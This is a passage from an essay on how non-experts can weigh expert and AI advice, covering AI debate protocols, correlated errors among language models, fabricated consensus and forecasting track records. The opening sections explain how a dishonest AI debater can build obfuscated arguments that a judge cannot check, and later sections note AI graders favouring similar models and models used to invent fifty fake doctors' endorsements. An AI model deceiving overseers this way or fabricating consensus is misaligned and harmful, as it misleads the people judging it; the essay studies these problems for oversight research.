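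They had no answer to what they call obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater can build a long argument in which a few steps are false and neither side knows which. The debater picks a plausible subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues from that subclaim to the answer, then defends the subclaim in the same way, and repeats this for each new subclaim. If the answer is wrong, some of the subclaims will be false, but the debater doesn't need to know which.

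Prime numbers again give a simple case. A computer can quickly show that a very large number isn't prime without finding its factors, which can be far harder. Suppose Alice falsely claims that such a number is prime. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and says that none contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one of these ten claims is false. To identify it, he would have to find a factor, and much of the world's encryption relies on that being impractical. If he picks a range at random, he will probably pick an empty one, and Alice will look honest.

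Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would succeed, because Bob could explain to the judge that factors are hard to find. But they could construct similar arguments for every physics question they studied, and saw no way to distinguish them from honest ones. A true conclusion may also need a long argument that fails if any step is wrong. In both cases, one debater says an error is unlikely, the other says there must be one somewhere, and almost every step the judge inspects is correct.

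She learns little from checking a sample of steps if a single false one could ruin the argument. Suppose the argument has 1,000 steps and one is false. If she checks 20 at random, she has only a 2 per cent chance of finding it. Finding no error is therefore only about 1.02 times as likely if every step is true as it is if one is false. Now suppose the argument is robust, so that its conclusion could be wrong only if at least 100 steps were false. If 100 were false, 20 checks would reveal an error about 88 per cent of the time, so finding none would be about 8 times as likely if every step were true.

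Real experts face this problem even when they are honest. Barnes and Christiano think an expert can be justifiably 90 per cent confident in many more cases than she can prove step by step to a layperson. Part of her confidence may come from having seen thousands of similar cases. Wichmann may have known that Köhler's comparison with smokers was misleading long before he could have explained why to a television audience.

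### Making the arguer find the weak point

One response is to stop requiring the critic to find the error. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), Alice, the prover, still breaks her argument into subclaims, but Bob, the estimator, only has to say how probable each one is. Alice then picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks Bob got wrong, says whether his estimate is too high or too low, and breaks that subclaim into smaller ones. They repeat the process until the last step, when a human judges the remaining claim. Alice's reward is larger the further off Bob's estimate was, provided she named the right direction.

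Suppose Alice makes ten subclaims, exactly one of them is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 10 per cent chance of being false. The one Alice picks is probably true, so his estimate is off by only 10 percentage points and she gains little. If she does the same again with the next ten, he is off by about 1 point. Hiding the error from Bob no longer helps her, because she can't find it either.

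Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can hold its own on average against a dishonest prover without using vastly more computation. The estimator's computation grows exponentially with the number of subclaims at each step, so that number has to stay small. The guarantee also assumes that the human judges the final claim correctly.

An honest prover can be sure of winning only if her answer is true, she can answer every subquestion her argument raises, and the argument is stable. An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts can't add up to a large doubt about the whole. If each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes must be at most ρ × ε, where ρ is fairly small.

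Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the question is whether most of them do. At least a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to change the answer. If each has at most a 2 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that a quarter of them are wrong at once is at most 8 per cent, which is four times as high, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are. In a chain of 20 steps that all have to be right, a 2 per cent doubt about each step can add up to a 40 per cent doubt about the conclusion, so ρ is 20.

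A larger ρ also lowers the average reward an honest prover is guaranteed, which is 1 ÷ ρ^(d+1), where *d* is the number of times the debaters break a claim down. With three breakdowns, the guarantee is 1/256 if ρ = 4 and 1/160,000 if ρ = 20. Bob would need far more computation to keep a dishonest prover's average reward below the smaller figure.

The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct, because it can't distinguish them from obfuscated ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as the safer error, and think people should distrust conclusions that depend very precisely on many uncertain judgements. But the prover may be unable to find a stable argument for some true conclusions. The original proof also contained a mistake in the definition of stability, which the July 2026 version corrects. The result is purely mathematical, so experiments will have to show how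 often real arguments are stable enough.

### What a public dispute usually lacks

Suppose a car manufacturer and a health charity use the same AI model to argue about the nitrogen oxide limit. They would be equally skilled only in a narrow sense. The manufacturer could pay for more computing time and have the model test hundreds of drafts on sample audiences. The company might also have emissions data the charity has never seen. An opponent can protect listeners from selective evidence only if it has access to what the other side left out.

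The two sides may not represent all the interests at stake either. If both prefer to talk about diesel cars, neither has a reason to mention that wood stoves pollute too. A third party could bring this up, but a debate between two speakers doesn't include one.

Public debates also seldom require speakers to answer each other's points. On *Anne Will*, Köhler did not have to stay with his comparison between smokers and city-dwellers until someone had settled it. In an AI debate, the debaters would have gone on to argue about whether the comparison holds for people who are already ill, then perhaps about whether a particular study had included such people, which a viewer could look up. A talk show moves on to the next guest long before that. Online, a speaker can leave the conversation and repeat the claim to people who never saw the reply.

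Even a strict moderator could not narrow every question to a single fact. Whether the limit is justified depends on hundreds of studies, and Irving and colleagues are unsure whether following one line of argument gives the right result when many weak pieces of evidence have to be combined. A debater could win by discrediting the weakest study. To prevent this, they suggest making debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that attacking a weak point helps an opponent only if the debater who made it overstated their confidence in it.

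Finally, most people don't hear the two sides together. A patient whose chatbot argues against an operation usually hears only the chatbot, and her doctor has no chance to reply to it.

She can create some of the missing conditions herself. She can ask one AI system for the best case for the operation and another for the best case against it, limit both to 100 words, and give each the other's strongest point to answer. If they end up disagreeing about what her hospital's guidelines recommend, she can read the guidelines, but if they disagree about how to interpret a survival statistic, the dispute is shorter and she still has to decide which system to believe. This method may also fail if both systems have learned the same mistake, since neither will point it out.

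## When agreement among experts counts, and when it is one opinion repeated

A patient whose doctor and two chatbots all recommend the same operation will probably feel surer than if she had heard only from the doctor. Agreement from other experts is the second source of evidence on Goldman's list, and it looks easier to use than a debate because she only has to count. But she could be counting one opinion two or three times if the chatbots learned the same mistake or the doctor got his recommendation from one of them.

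### What a second opinion adds

Goldman works out the value of agreement with likelihood ratios. Suppose an expert, X, believes a claim. For a novice who learns only this, the ratio is

probability that X believes the claim if it is true ÷ probability that X believes it if it is false

Now suppose she learns that another expert, Y, believes it too. The ratio for the two beliefs together is

probability that X and Y both believe the claim if it is true ÷ probability that both believe it if it is false

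The probability that both believe it is the probability that X does, multiplied by the probability that Y does given that X does. The ratio therefore splits into two factors:

ratio for both = ratio for X alone × (probability that Y agrees with X if the claim is true ÷ probability that Y agrees with X if it is false)

The term in brackets is everything Y contributes. If a guru's disciples believe whatever he believes, each is certain to agree with him whether the claim is true or false, so the bracketed term is 1 ÷ 1 and the ratio is the same as with the guru alone. Even a thousand disciples add nothing, though each is exactly as reliable as the guru. Goldman uses this case to criticize a 1981 model by Lehrer and Wagner, which gives some weight to anyone who does better than chance and so would count every disciple.

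Y need not be a perfect copy for this to happen. Suppose he repeats only 40 per cent of X's opinions, but is as likely to repeat a false one as a true one. The bracket is then 0.4 ÷ 0.4, which is again 1. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. Y adds evidence only if he meets this condition:

probability that Y agrees with X when X is right > probability that Y agrees with X when X is wrong

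Two sources are conditionally independent if, once you know the truth, learning one source's opinion doesn't help you predict the other's. Goldman's condition requires only partial conditional independence, and it doesn't require the sources to disagree often. Two good eyewitnesses will usually agree because both saw the same event.

The table shows what several kinds of second source add on a yes-or-no question when X is right 80 per cent of the time. The last column gives the confidence of a novice who began at even odds.

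| Second source | Agrees when X is right | Agrees when X is wrong | Ratio for both | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 4 | 80% |
| Copy of X | 100% | 100% | 4 | 80% |
| Non-discriminating reflector | 40% | 40% | 4 | 80% |
| Partly dependent | 90% | 60% | 6 | 86% |
| Independent, as reliable as X | 80% | 20% | 16 | 94% |

As with the guru's teaching, four people repeating a rumour count as one source if they all accepted it uncritically from the same place. Goldman describes two ways in which a second believer can add to the evidence provided by the first. The second may reach the claim without relying on the first, for example by running a separate experiment. Or the second may hear the claim from the first, look for objections the first never considered, and accept the claim only after finding answers to them. In both cases, the second believer might have rejected the claim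 if the first had been wrong.

### When the smaller group should win

Suppose three scientists support a claim on the basis of separate experiments, and each is right 80 per cent of the time. Each is four times as likely to be right as wrong, so together they favour the claim by 4 × 4 × 4, or 64, to 1. Fifty other people reject the claim because a leader does, and the leader is also right 80 per cent of the time. The fifty only repeat the leader's opinion, so together with the leader they count against the claim by just 4 to 1. The novice should divide 64 by 4 and conclude that the odds are 16 to 1 in favour of the claim.

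The larger group can provide weaker evidence than the smaller one even when its members do some of their own thinking. Suppose three experts each rely on a fourth to the degree shown in the "partly dependent" row, and don't otherwise influence one another. Together, the four give a ratio of 4 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or 13.5, while two independent experts give 16.

Goldman would not advise a novice to side with creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary scientists, because he assumes that creationists rely more on their leaders for their opinions. He thinks numbers can settle a dispute when almost every expert is on one side and the novice has reason to think those experts criticise each other's work. But experts are more often closely divided, and he thinks a simple count then seldom justifies choosing a side.

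A close vote would be weak evidence even if every voter were independent. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, consider 14 independent advisers who are each right 70 per cent of the time. If they split eight to six, the majority has an 84.5 per cent chance of being right. The chance is the same when only two such advisers vote and they agree, because the six minority votes cancel six of the eight majority votes.

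The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice could assume experts formed their views independently until she has evidence that they didn't. Goldman disagrees because experts in the same field very often share teachers and influences, even when they haven't influenced each other. His objection is stronger for language models, which learn from much of the same text.

### Asking the same model again

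A chatbot's answer varies from one run to the next, because language models choose their words partly at random. Engineers exploit this by asking one model the same question many times and taking the most common answer, a technique called self-consistency. This removes occasional mistakes but keeps those the model makes most of the time.

In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) compared asking one model many times with asking several models once each. On 30 problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition, the majority answer from 32 runs of one model was right 43 per cent of the time, and accuracy had stopped improving after about eight runs. Four models from different developers, answering once each, reached 70 per cent. Part of that gap could come from the other models being better at mathematics, so Liu also compared panels matched for size and for their members' accuracy. The mixed panels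 were still more accurate, by 12.5 to 16.7 percentage points.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for small models making rough estimates of quantities. The errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of about 0.9, compared with about 0.6 for answers from two different models. A correlation of 0 means that one error does not help predict the other, and 1 means that the errors rise and fall together perfectly.

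Asking a chatbot the same question several times is still useful. If it recommends surgery three times and then physiotherapy twice, the patient learns not to rely heavily on either answer. If it recommends surgery all five times, she learns that its answer is stable, which is some evidence that it is right, but far less than she would get from five doctors who agreed.

### Different models, same mistakes

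Asking models from different companies may not produce independent opinions, because models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of several hundred models to multiple-choice questions. It looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, since two accurate models will naturally agree on most of the rest. In one collection of 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. In another, of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Errors were more alike among models from the same company, and also among more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

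Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable. Their measure of similarity corrects for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A score of 0 means that two models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would. The partly dependent source in the table above would score 0.5 on a simple version of this measure. Both sources are right 80 per cent of the time. If they were independent, they would be both right or both wrong on 68 per cent of questions, but the actual figure is 84 per cent. The full measure also counts two different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the probability each model assigns to each option.

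AI models also tend to give higher marks to models similar to themselves. When Goel and colleagues had one of Alibaba's Qwen models grade other models' written answers, it marked a smaller Qwen model 71 per cent correct and a model from Meta 67 per cent. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, Meta's model scored higher, with 51 per cent against 41. A novice who asks one AI which of two others to believe may therefore learn only which of them is more like the AI judging them.

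Rough arithmetic shows how much these similarities reduce what she can learn from two advisers' agreement. Liu measured how strongly errors correlate between repeated runs of one model, between different models in one family (models a developer builds along the same lines), and between models from different families. The table applies these correlations to two advisers who are each right 80 per cent of the time on a yes-or-no question and who agree.

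| Two advisers who agree | Correlation of errors | Ratio for both | Confidence from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 0 | 16 | 94% |
| Models from different families | 0.47 | 6.2 | 86% |
| Different models from one family | 0.52 | 5.9 | 85% |
| Two runs of one model | 0.68 | 5.0 | 83% |

One adviser alone would have made her 80 per cent confident. Asking a second company's model is only slightly better than running the first model again, and both fall well short of an independent opinion. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found similar correlations on a mixed set of questions, 0.53 between models in the same family and 0.46 between models in different families.

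Even experts who have not copied each other or shared training can make the same mistakes, because some questions are hard enough to make unrelated people fail together. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) examined copies of a model that observed the same player in the card game Hanabi. Differences in how hard the players were to read were enough to make joint errors 3.8 to 11.2 times as common as they would be if the models erred independently. Mixing different models did not remove this effect. If a question misleads most of the people who try to answer it, their agreement is weak evidence even if they worked separately.

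### What a large panel is worth

Adding more models helps less and less. If *k* advisers' errors have an average correlation of *r*, a standard formula gives the number of independent advisers they amount to:

effective number = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 among nine AI judges, which makes them equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, even a hundred judges would be equivalent to only 2.5. All nine were right on 290 of 1,000 items and all nine were wrong on 51, whereas independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on less than one. Even if the nine gave the same wrong answer on all 51, a unanimous verdict would still be right about 85 per cent of the time, but a novice who assumed the judges were independent would be almost certain of it. For questions about images, *Hidden Clones* (2026)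 estimates that 17 models from eight families are equivalent to 2.5 to 3.6 independent voters.

Chen shows that an average over pairs can still underestimate how often the whole group fails together. He gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and every model failed the same 17 (5.2 per cent). The correlations between pairs predicted only 2.3 per cent. A few problems seem to be too hard for every model, and comparing models in pairs does not reveal how many. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 8 per cent.

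When several models get the same question wrong, a novice is in less danger if their answers differ, because the disagreement is a warning. Mistaken models usually do give different answers to a mathematics problem with thousands of possible answers. Liu's four models never agreed on one wrong answer to the competition problems, and on a larger set of 500 problems they were right 99.5 per cent of the time when they were unanimous. Multiple-choice questions have fewer wrong answers to choose from, and one of them may be particularly plausible. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, but the vote could not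 show which one.

A patient's question about whether to have an operation is more like the law test, since it has only two answers. She would learn more by asking each system for specifics, such as the expected survival rate or the most likely complication, because systems that are guessing will agree on those less often. They could still agree on a wrong figure if they had all learned it from the same source. On graduate-level science questions, Liu found cases where all four models applied the same mistaken convention, such as reporting a quantity in the default textbook unit.

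Those science results call for some caution, because something in the way Liu ran the models probably lowered their scores. Liu's panel answered only 46 per cent of one broad knowledge test correctly, but Chen found that one member of the panel, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was right on 85 per cent of a sample from the same test.

People who receive several opinions tend to pick one of them, and according to *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), which studied advice from panels of AI systems, they rarely do better than they would by averaging. But averaging can also do badly with language models. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) had 15 models forecast events that happened after their training ended. Their average forecast had a mean squared error of 0.313, worse than the 0.25 for always answering "50 per cent". A formula that weighted the models, fitted to earlier questions, reached 0.241. It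 tended to give more weight to models whose errors differed from the others', and hardly any extra weight to the most accurate ones. A sample of 15 models is weak evidence about the weights, but this pattern is what Goldman's analysis would predict. A novice could not have found those weights herself, because fitting the formula required 160 questions with known answers.

Models can also do better than a count of their separate answers if they discuss the question first. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) found that small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better when they talked to each other before answering than when their separate answers were simply combined. The improvement depended on the models coming from different families. These models resemble Goldman's second kind of believer, who hears a claim from someone else but might have found what was wrong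 with it.

### Experts who consulted the same model

Human experts can lose their independence without knowing it. Suppose two doctors ask the same chatbot about a case, and it is right 80 per cent of the time. Each doctor accepts its advice 90 per cent of the time when it is right and 60 per cent when it is wrong, and neither talks to the other. Each doctor is then right 80 per cent of the time, like the chatbot. If they agree, the patient may think they were 16 times as likely to agree on the right answer as on the wrong one. The correct figure is 8.5, because sometimes they agree after both accepting the same bad advice. If they accepted all its advice, the figure would be 4.

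If the patient has already asked the chatbot herself, one doctor who agrees with its answer in this way multiplies her odds by only 1.5. Agreement from an equally reliable doctor who had never seen that answer would multiply them by 4.

Some evidence suggests that AI makes people's work more alike. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) reviews experiments in which ChatGPT improved individual stories but made them less varied as a group. It also discusses a prediction that researchers who rely on one model will make more similar choices in their analyses. This would be a particular problem for peer review, in which a journal or conference asks several experts to judge a paper separately. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) describes a finding that AI reviewers take more than half of their criticisms from a paper's appendix. In reviews for ICLR, a machine-learning conference, the share of criticisms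 taken from the appendix rose from 11.3 per cent for the 2026 meeting to 27.6 per cent for 2027. Three reviews that criticise the same appendix may therefore not be three independent opinions.

The effects on decisions may be smaller. ICML, another machine-learning conference, ran a randomised trial in 2026 that allowed some reviewers limited use of AI and banned it for others. Reviews were 5.5 to 7 per cent longer where AI was allowed, but scores and decisions hardly changed. These results don't show how often two reviewers make the same mistake, because average scores can stay the same while individual errors become more alike.

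In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) looked for this kind of influence among forecasters on Metaculus, a website where people estimate the probability of future events, using 179 questions that were open both before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The forecasts moved towards those language models would have produced, but they were also moving towards the truth, and that accounted for the change. The study had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an influence of the size it estimated. It also compared forecasts from before November 2022 with the first ones after 1 February 2023, when few people had got into the habit of asking a chatbot. And these forecasters were more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to defer to them, while a general practitioner in 2026 may have more reason to.

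Spiro also reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The 0.77 figure probably exaggerates how much the models have in common, because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome. If two forecasters who knew nothing separately answered "50 per cent" to every question, their errors would have a correlation of 1.

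### Invented consensus

The guru's disciples are at least real people, whereas a language model can write the opinions of people who don't exist, such as fifty doctors who each praise a drug in their own style and for their own reasons. A suspicious reader could once detect a campaign that sent out fifty copies of one letter by searching for the sentences they shared, but a model can word each letter differently.

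If a company would invent the fifty doctors whether or not the drug worked, their agreement is equally likely either way, which is a ratio of 1. But a novice may be unable to tell invented doctors from real ones, and that weakens the evidence from real agreement too. Suppose fifty real doctors would publicly endorse 60 per cent of effective drugs and 2 per cent of ineffective ones. Their endorsement would have a ratio of 30, and a novice who began at even odds should become 97 per cent confident that the drug works. Now suppose that for 30 per cent of drugs, effective or not, a company invents fifty endorsements that look just like real ones. The novice will see fifty endorsements for 72 per cent of effective drugs and 31 per cent of ineffective ones. The ratio falls to 2.3 and her confidence to 70 per cent, even when the doctors are real. Waiting for five hundred endorsements would not help,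 since the company can invent those as easily as fifty.

An experiment with AI agents suggests that people respond to apparent agreement. *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) measured people's opinions and confidence at five points while a group of agents shared views with them. In one condition most agents agreed, in another a minority dissented, and in a third agreement spread through the group over time. The differences between the conditions were clear on factual questions and smaller on questions of value. The paper suggests that a majority can make people change their minds faster and deliberate less, and that watching agreement grow can make them overconfident. Whoever runs the agents can decide when each one changes its view, so one more agent agreeing gave people no new evidence about a factual question.

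People do not seem to discount repeated opinions naturally. Sasahara and colleagues cite experiments in which individuals and small groups often treated related signals as if they were independent. They also cite a study of AI panels in which a single dissenting adviser made people less likely to conform. Hearing even one honest adviser among many invented ones may therefore do a novice some good.

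### Can a novice judge independence?

Levy accepts that agreement among independent experts is strong evidence, but argues that a novice cannot tell whether experts are independent enough. People who reject a scientific consensus often admit that most specialists disagree with them but attribute this to groupthink, as opponents of climate science regularly do. To answer them, the novice would have to know how climate scientists came to agree.

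Scientists also depend on one another far more than outsiders realise, and not only when they write papers together, as Hardwig's 99 physicists did. A biologist may accept the theory of evolution partly on trust and reject hypotheses that conflict with it. Much of this dependence is healthy. Levy thinks it takes detailed knowledge of a field to tell when it becomes excessive, since the right amount for a computational linguist may be wrong for a glaciologist. Goldman's judgement about creationists faces the same difficulty, because he assumes that his novice knows roughly what philosophers know about how the two sides form their beliefs, and many novices don't.

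A referee suggested to Levy that novices could look at visible patterns, such as who trained whom and who cites whom over several generations. Levy agrees that these patterns expose cranks, but doubts that they expose sophisticated imitators, who can recruit people with real credentials and blame gatekeeping for how rarely they are cited.

Even without knowing the field, a novice can sometimes discover that several opinions share an origin, and so avoid counting one opinion several times. She can notice that two chatbots run on the same model, if their makers disclose it, or that six newspaper articles quote the same press release. She can ask her doctor whether he consulted an AI system, which one, and whether he had made up his mind beforehand.

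But with such facts, she can show that sources are connected much more easily than she can show that they are not. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions both got wrong, and they knew of no public statement linking the two. Different brand names can also mislead. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), the two different models with the most similar errors were one of Google's Gemma models and one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Their errors were more alike than those of two Qwen models of different sizes.

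She can also watch whether her sources ever disagree. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that if 20 independent advisers are each right 90 per cent of the time, there will be at least two on each side in about 61 per cent of cases, and they will be unanimous in only 12 per cent. If 20 AI systems nearly always give her the same answer to difficult questions, either they are much more accurate than that or they are not independent. She may be unable to tell which, since easy questions also produce agreement, but she should not be reassured by agreement alone.

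None of these checks is enough to settle a charge of groupthink against a whole field. If Köhler was right about the epidemiologists' mistake, all 400 nitrogen oxide studies could contain it, so counting them would not answer him. Evidence from a different method, such as laboratory experiments on how the gases affect lung tissue, would be more useful because it could have come out differently if the epidemiologists were wrong. A viewer can understand why that would help, but she would probably need a specialist to tell her whether the experiments are good.

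## Track records, credentials and test scores

A novice who can't judge a field's methods may still be able to learn how often those methods have led to right answers. Goldman lists track records last among his cues, but he thinks they may be the best evidence a novice can get. They also depend less than the other cues on how well anyone argues.

### Checking answers one could not have given

A novice can sometimes judge an astronomer's track record without learning any astronomy, even though counting his correct answers seems to require trusted answers of her own. Goldman argues that whether a statement is esoteric (she can't check it) or exoteric (she can) depends on her position. His example is the statement that there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. Most people today could only guess whether it is true, but anyone on a Santa Fe street that day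 will be able to tell. If someone's predictions of this kind keep coming true, a novice can infer that he has information or methods she lacks.

Repairs give quicker results. An untrained person usually can't say what would fix a broken air conditioner, but after a technician replaces a part, she can check whether cold air comes out. His claim that the part would work has then gone from esoteric to exoteric. Goldman applies this to sick patients too, provided that treated patients recover faster than untreated ones. This comparison matters because many patients may recover anyway. Suppose 70 in 100 people with a certain back pain recover within a month without the right exercises, and 85 in 100 recover with them. A single recovery then has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2, so a patient who feels better has learned little about her physiotherapist.

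A good record can also be luck, but luck becomes less plausible as the number of possible answers grows. Goldman points out that a patient is in effect asking her doctor which of tens of thousands of medicines will help, and that the engineers who first tried to land a spacecraft on the Moon had indefinitely many series of steps to choose from. An expert who is right 80 per cent of the time is 1.6 times as likely as someone who guesses to answer a yes-or-no question correctly, and 800 times as likely if the question has 1,000 equally plausible answers. About 14 correct yes-or-no answers in a row would provide as much evidence as one correct answer to a question with 1,000 options.

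In a dispute between two experts, neither is likely to be guessing, so their records will differ less. Suppose one is right 80 per cent of the time and the other 60 per cent, their mistakes are independent, and they contradict each other on a yes-or-no question. The better one is then right with a probability of

(0.8 × 0.4) ÷ (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.73

The novice also has to know those two percentages, and short records are unreliable. Someone who is right 60 per cent of the time will get at least eight out of ten questions right about one time in six. To tell the two experts apart with reasonable confidence, she would need roughly 80 answers from each. Few human experts have given that many checkable answers, and Goldman accepts that a novice will only occasionally know the experts' records. A juror, for example, can't leave the courtroom to look them up.

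### From verified experts to diplomas

A few experts with good track records can make many others credible by training and vouching for them. Goldman treats a degree as a form of agreement. The people who award it believe the student has mastered what they consider the fundamental methods and basic facts. By itself, a degree shows only that the student agrees with her teachers, and the same is true of a diploma in astrology. A medical degree is better evidence because some of the people in the chain of teachers behind it gave treatments that others could see working, and their trainees probably have similar information and methods.

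A credential can be weak evidence of expertise. Goldman notes that some experts teach badly or certify weak students, so a novice has reason to ask about an expert's training as well as their credentials. A profession may also award many credentials without having shown much success. Goldman gives the example of mental health care, citing a 1994 book by Robyn Dawes that cast serious doubt on its practitioners' expertise.

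Anderson relies on credentials more than Goldman does. Levy reports that Anderson's ranking rises from people with an undergraduate degree to those with a master's, those with a doctorate, active researchers, and winners of major grants and awards. Anderson thinks a simple web search is enough to place most speakers. Both guests on *Anne Will* were professors, so their titles would not have separated them. But only Wichmann had done research on nitrogen oxides, so a few minutes' work would have been enough to rank him higher.

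### Disputed successes

Levy agrees that a track record can help someone choose between two mechanics, but he thinks it helps less than it seems to. If the new brake pads work, that shows the mechanic can fit brake pads, but not that the old ones needed replacing. The customer could ask how often her friends' mechanics recommend new pads, but her friends may drive less, or on flatter roads. A fair comparison would need a large sample of drivers assigned to mechanics at random.

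In public controversies, experts often disagree about what counts as a success. During the COVID-19 pandemic, economists accused epidemiologists of ignoring the indirect harm that lockdowns did to public health. Lockdowns probably prevented many deaths from the virus but probably also did harm through isolation and lost economic activity, and both effects are hard to measure. Researchers have not even settled how the 2008 recession affected mortality. Levy cites estimates of at least 10,000 extra suicides in Europe and North America and more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths in mostly rich countries, but also evidence that overall mortality tends to fall in a recession. Sometimes one side creates confusion on purpose, for example by claiming that climate scientists have manipulated the temperature record.

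Levy adds that where a record is clear, people have usually used it already, so the dispute doesn't last. This is a good point about old controversies, but it applies less to AI systems, because new ones appear so often that many people rely on one without looking for its record.

Long disputes also tend to have people with excellent credentials on both sides. Levy mentions Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, who became an ally of those casting doubt on climate science. Such campaigns also set up their own institutions and prizes. *Misplaced trust in expertise* describes a television producer with no medical training who heads an anti-vaccination group he created, so a novice who searches for him will find that he has a title.

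*Misplaced trust in expertise* describes "rogue experts" as more dangerous than impostors. Rogue experts are competent in a field but repeatedly make claims about some topic in it without adequate reasons. Luc Montagnier shared the 2008 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine and later made wild claims about DNA teleportation and COVID-19 vaccines. Anderson's ranking would have placed him near the top.

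An expert can be wrong without being a rogue. In 1877, the astronomer Giovanni Schiaparelli reported straight lines on Mars. They turned out to be an illusion, but his conclusion was reasonable given what telescopes of the time showed. Percival Lowell then announced that the lines were strips of vegetation beside irrigation ditches dug by intelligent aliens. Trained astronomers could see that he had no grounds for this, but the public loved it.

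A novice who can't rank the experts herself can ask who is qualified to rank them. But Levy argues that people who disagree about the experts will seldom agree about the assessors, who may have interests or shared opinions of their own. He concludes that credentials only extend trust people already have. Someone who doesn't trust universities, for example, will learn nothing from a professor's title.

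Goldman's partial answer is that a good chain of credentials starts with something people without expertise could observe, such as an eclipse on the predicted day. Levy could reply that a novice takes most of these successes on trust too, since she did not see them herself. That is true, but reporting an eclipse takes no expertise, and a great many people would have to be lying or mistaken for the reports to be false. Levy's objection is much stronger in fields where nobody outside the profession has ever been able to see a success.

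### Beyond the reach of argument

Using AI to win arguments doesn't help an expert build a track record, because changing what listeners believe usually has no effect on whether a prediction comes true. For example, an AI system might convince everyone in Santa Fe that an eclipse will come a day early, but the sky will still stay bright that day.

Experts can sometimes influence their own track records. A famous analyst who predicts a run on a bank may cause one. More often, a good arguer can affect how predictions are scored. If someone predicts "serious economic trouble" within a year, a capable AI could defend that prediction as correct after almost any year. A prediction is useful for a track record only if it states what would count as success, by what date, and who will decide.

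### One perfect record in 1,024

Anyone who makes enough predictions can produce a perfect record, even if the predictions are precise. Suppose a swindler writes to 1,024 people every week for ten weeks, telling each whether a share price will rise or fall. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible series of ten forecasts, and he sends each person a different one. Whatever the price does, one person receives ten correct forecasts, ten people receive nine, and 45 receive eight. He then offers to sell the person who received ten correct forecasts an eleventh, which has an even chance of being right.

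That reader has seen ten correct predictions out of ten, which a guesser would manage once in 1,024 attempts. An expert who is right 80 per cent of the time would manage it about 11 per cent of the time, so such an expert is about 110 times as likely as a guesser to produce this record. This calculation is correct for her, because she was very unlikely to be the lucky reader. But she also has to consider how many strangers who send out share tips are swindlers. If she believed before the first letter came that 999 in 1,000 were, she should now think there is only about a 10 per cent chance that this one is an expert.

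Other people should draw a different conclusion if the swindler publishes the lucky reader's testimonial. His scheme always produces such a reader, while a real expert of this quality gets ten out of ten only 11 per cent of the time. For someone who sees only the testimonial and is choosing between these two explanations, the likelihood ratio of expert to swindler is 0.11, so the perfect record counts against the seller.

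A language model makes the scheme easier to run and more convincing. It can write a plausible argument for each of the 10,240 forecasts and publish each series under a different name. After ten weeks the swindler deletes 1,023 of the names, and the public sees only the one analyst who was right every week, with a plausible argument for each forecast.

Preventing this takes three safeguards. Forecasters should register their predictions in advance in a public, dated record, so that nobody can claim afterwards to have known all along. That alone wouldn't stop the swindler, who sent every forecast in time, so someone also has to count all the attempts, including the failures. Each forecaster also needs a fixed identity, because otherwise he could abandon the names under which he failed. A novice without access to such a register can start her own count after choosing a source. A reader who had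 received only correct forecasts from the swindler would have one chance in 1,024 of seeing ten more.

Selection can happen even when nobody is cheating. Levy mentions the file-drawer effect in science, where unsuccessful studies are harder to publish, so summaries of the published ones often exaggerate how well a treatment works. Stories about successful AI forecasters may be selected in the same way. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes a company founder he met who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market where people bet on future events. Another founder said his company was beating the stock market by 25 per cent. Alexander believes both men but grants that the second result could be luck.

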